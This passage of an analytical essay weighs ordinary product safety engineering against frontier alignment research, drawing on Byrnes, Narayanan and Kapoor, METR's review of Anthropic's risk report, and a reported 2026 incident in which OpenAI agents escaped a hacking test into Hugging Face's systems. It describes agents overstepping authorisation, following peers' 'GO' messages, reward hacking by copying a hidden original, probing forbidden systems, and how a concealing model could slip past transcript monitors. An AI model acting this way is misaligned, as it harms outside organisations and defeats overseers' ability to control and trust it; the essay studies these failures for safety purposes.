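The other weak step is the claim that misuse is on track to be solved. A filter that works at launch can stop working later, so somebody has to keep checking it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog. The post adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and that the disclosure led to a less favourable rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Frontier-risk researchers can design a safeguard against such weapons, but it protects nobody if the people monitoring it miss a fault for most of a year.

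Research on misalignment does not always spread easily either. Orr has pointed out that many results from small models do not hold for large ones, which makes much of that research of little use at the frontier. Researchers outside the big companies can often study only small models.

The commenter was also advising individuals on where to work, not companies on how to treat their existing staff. A company could reasonably hire its next ten researchers for alignment and still promote the engineer who discovers that a filter has been failing. The argument about risk supports ranking research priorities, but it doesn't justify treating maintenance as junior work.

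### Whether old safety methods suit new AI

Some people who worry about extinction think their own community undervalues ordinary engineering. Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, complained on Twitter in 2021 that this community had rejected the safety practices of other fields wholesale. He called this "one of the dumbest mistakes" that such a smart group had ever made. In 2022 he said people should write a real specification, which he imagined as hundreds of pages setting out how AI should behave in each area of use and how much error was acceptable.

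Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour ordinary methods, but for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. A new ability has little effect until someone builds it into a product and organisations change how they work, which took decades with electricity. Where mistakes can have serious consequences, safety requirements slow adoption further. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to keep each round of learning on real roads small enough to be safe.

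One of their examples is a program from Epic, a health software company, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. An expert on misalignment would have no particular advantage in finding this fault. Somebody had to ask what each field in the data meant and when a doctor filled it in, just as the bank has to ask about job length.

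Narayanan and Kapoor say their view describes the median outcome they expect, but they don't put a probability on it. That limits how far their argument applies to research on unlikely disasters. Someone who thought AI had a 90 percent chance of turning out to be normal technology could still want to spend heavily on the other 10 percent. They reply that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI is normal. That is a good reason to be wary of drastic laws, but research on misalignment is much cheaper and does far less damage if it proves unnecessary.

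AI companies may also be an exception to slow adoption. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) lists among criticisms of the company that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of its AI development tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption would limit AI's effects however fast the methods improve, so this figure does not refute them. But an AI company can start using a new model on the day training ends, without the regulators and cautious physicians who slow adoption in a hospital.

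Steven Byrnes answers Achiam directly in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes has been a full-time alignment researcher since 2021. Before that he was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a spacecraft that flew into the Sun's corona. He lists what such engineers do and asks whether anyone could do it for an AI that founds and runs an innovative company for years without human help. The table applies his list to the shoe shop's email agent and follows his argument about the AI that runs a company.

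| Practice | The shoe shop's email agent | An AI that founds and runs a company |
|---|---|---|
| State exactly what the system should do | Answer questions about the sender's orders and refund up to $50 | Nobody can, because its value lies in doing things that nobody has thought of |
| State the conditions it will face | Emails from customers and sometimes from attackers | A world that this AI and others like it may have changed radically |
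| Understand the system well enough to predict how it will behave | Possible for the refund limit, but not for the language model | Nobody has this understanding |
| Test it at full scale in realistic conditions | A trial with real customers and a low limit on refunds | No safe test can give the AI a real chance to take power |
| Check every part, study near misses and hire careful people | Possible at modest cost | Necessary, but Byrnes doubts that AI companies have the ability, culture or time |

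Byrnes uses Amazon to explain the first row. In 1994 nobody could have written instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had invented one. For the same reason, nobody could write instructions in advance for much of what a very capable AI would do. Byrnes thinks Achiam's specification would also fail if it listed only what the AI must not do, because a capable AI that follows the letter of the rules will find loopholes, however long the list is. If developers could make it follow the spirit of the rules, the single rule "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages of them.

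A commenter on the essay suggested STPA as a way around the problem, since it doesn't require a full specification of what the system does. This works well for the email agent. The shop can't predict every sentence the agent will write, but it can make a $5,000 refund impossible with a few lines of ordinary code that an engineer fully understands. Much of product safety engineering involves putting parts that people understand around a model they don't. Byrnes replies that, for the AI that runs a company, nobody knows how to engineer even "don't break the law" to that standard.

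Another commenter proposed that engineers aim for very high reliability on narrow tasks. Byrnes agreed that this is better than nothing, but compared it to designing a car for a warm, dry indoor track. The car may work 99.99 percent of the time on that track and still fail at high speed in cold rain. Engineers who understand tyres and brakes well enough can predict how a car will handle rain, but nobody yet understands language models that well.

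Byrnes considers the old practices the bare minimum for getting a new system to work the first time. The spacecraft's instrument had to work the first time, and so would an AI with the opportunity to seize power irreversibly. He therefore agrees with Achiam that AI needs this discipline, and he blames OpenAI and its competitors for racing to build something that nobody yet knows how to engineer so carefully. His argument changes little about the ordinary product safety engineer's job as long as someone can say what the product is for, but it becomes more relevant as companies give their agents longer and vaguer tasks.

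### Two readings of the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and got into Hugging Face's systems, is a useful test of these views. OpenAI's remedies are largely practical. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* groups them into four areas: the security of its research systems, monitoring, incident response, and alignment training. The report describes groups of agents as a serious new threat but adds that they "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". Least privilege, separation of systems and strong authentication remain vital.

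OpenAI had plenty of ordinary faults to fix. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warnings. The agents also had access to an internet-connected shared service for installing software. Some of the tasks OpenAI gave them may have had no solution. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 percent), yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. A team that went through the test with an FMEA might have written "the task is impossible" in the failure column and given the agents an approved way to stop.

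In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of some of the practical steps but thinks OpenAI mistakenly diagnoses the problem as "mostly prosaic." He also complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the models' written reasoning, though OpenAI's accompanying blog post quotes a good deal of it.

Some of those quotations support him. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against finding the solution. Another stopped because the task did not call for attacking the real Hugging Face, then resumed when a different agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Isolating the test better would have kept these agents away from Hugging Face, but it would not have changed how they responded to finding a way out.

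OpenAI's training had also rewarded this kind of behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test environment, copied the original and got a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. Over a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the break-in, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch and shared data with one another without permission. The technical report calls the incident an "outlier scenario" involving a rare combination of events. Even if that is right, these trends suggest that the tendencies behind it were getting stronger.

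The everyday measures affected the models' behaviour as well as their surroundings, since adding ChatGPT's instructions and software could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If 20 percent of runs had included such an attempt, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.2 percent. That is excellent if the remaining attempts do little harm, but inadequate if one success could be catastrophic.

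One commenter on Byrnes's essay hoped that if 99.9 percent of AI agents behaved well, engineers could use redundancy to build a reliable system from imperfect parts, as they do with computers. The break-in gives this idea mixed support. Some agents refused to join in, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But others adopted goals from messages posted by their peers. Agents that can persuade one another do not fail independently, so redundancy protects less than it would if they did. A designer who relies on agents to check each other would also have to control how they communicate.

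OpenAI took at least one step well beyond routine repair when it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI, its largest planned run was still on hold in late August while staff gathered more evidence of alignment. Mowshowitz's description therefore seems a little unfair to what OpenAI did, though it fits much of what the company wrote.

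The incident also doesn't quite fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment. OpenAI never intended to release the model responsible for most of the break-in, yet it harmed another company. They could reply that giving a model tools and a path to the internet is a kind of deployment, even inside the company. In that case, the safety practices companies use for customers should begin much earlier, and product safety engineers would work in the research laboratory.

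Anthropic had a similar dispute over its own tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests, and the models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of this misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Both explanations can be true, so engineers should fix the network and researchers should also study the models' behaviour.

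### Why METR thought the risk was low

An outside review in October 2026 gave reason to doubt how much either kind of work had achieved. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

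The review was relatively lightweight, and METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say none of their conclusions changed during Anthropic's review.

Anthropic's own argument about risk depends on both fields. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. Those safeguards include monitoring, code review, isolated test environments and classifiers that block certain actions, all of which would be familiar to a product safety engineer. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is known or appears only in some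 contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it is pervasive and undiscovered. By Anthropic's estimate, then, the safeguards are least dependable when alignment research has failed to prevent or detect pervasive misalignment.

If METR is right, the low rating doesn't show that ordinary engineering is enough, or that alignment research has earned its prestige through results. It also gives a company little reassurance about its next model, because a risk that is low because models can't do much will rise as they improve, unless the safeguards or the training improve too.

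### What the disagreement depends on

The two sides disagree about how large the harm is, how much an extra person could do about it, how many people already work on it, and whether the methods transfer, though they often seem to be arguing about the status of two professions.

The size of the harm matters most. Suppose a product safety engineer prevents one death a year for ten years, saving ten lives. Preventing human extinction would save about 8 billion people now alive, so a researcher whose career lowers the probability of extinction by one in a billion saves eight lives on average. A career that lowers it by one in a million saves 8,000. No experiment could distinguish between these two careers or show that either had any effect. People who think extinction from AI is fairly likely find one in a million a modest estimate, and people who think it is close to impossible may reject both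 estimates.

The measure also determines which harms count. By the commenter's measure, "P(doom)", even the huge theft from Binance in October 2026 and a chatbot that encourages a vulnerable user's delusions hardly matter. But a drug company can't excuse a contaminated batch by pointing to its research on pandemics. Someone who believes a company owes a particular duty to the people its own product may hurt would reject the commenter's measure for the same reason, even if the arithmetic is correct.

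The second disagreement is over how much good an extra person can do. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic seems capable of achieving AI safety if it mainly requires operational excellence and people who care, but that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that. Product safety engineering has the better record of measured results, such as the fall in verbal abuse at DoorDash. Byrnes admits that he doesn't know what a rigorous engineering method for very capable AI would look like. That could justify funding many more people to look for one, or doubting that the next researcher will make much difference.

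Crowding weakens the case for sending every talented person into frontier-risk research. If a programme turns away most of its applicants, some of them could probably do more good by running a bank's safety tests than by applying again. But a crowded field can still neglect an important topic. None of the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues counted was about controlling a model that its developer does not trust, or specifically about the safety of interactions between AI systems. They expected companies to gain little incentive to study these interactions. Two years later, OpenAI was investigating agents that had organised themselves on a message board. Transformer also warns that a small, close-knit community can concentrate on a few fashionable topics. Some of the attention that product safety staff want might therefore do more good in the less fashionable parts of frontier-risk research.

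The evidence on transfer has improved since the exchange under Orr's post. To look for more incidents like its first four, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2 percent) that were flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. DoorDash's message filter uses much the same two-stage design. The most important lesson, that too narrow a search can miss serious cases, carried over too. An earlier, narrower search had missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. OpenAI also found that a review tool built for users of its coding agent would have flagged most of the dangerous actions it tested from the Hugging Face incident.

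These methods transfer when misbehaviour leaves traces that a monitor can read. OpenAI's agents made this easy by openly describing their attempts at deception in their reasoning, and there was little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. A model that concealed its intentions could get through both stages of such a search undetected. Product safety engineers have long experience with people who hide what they are doing, but they usually learn what they missed when a victim complains. A company could not safely wait for such a complaint if its model were capable of catastrophic harm.
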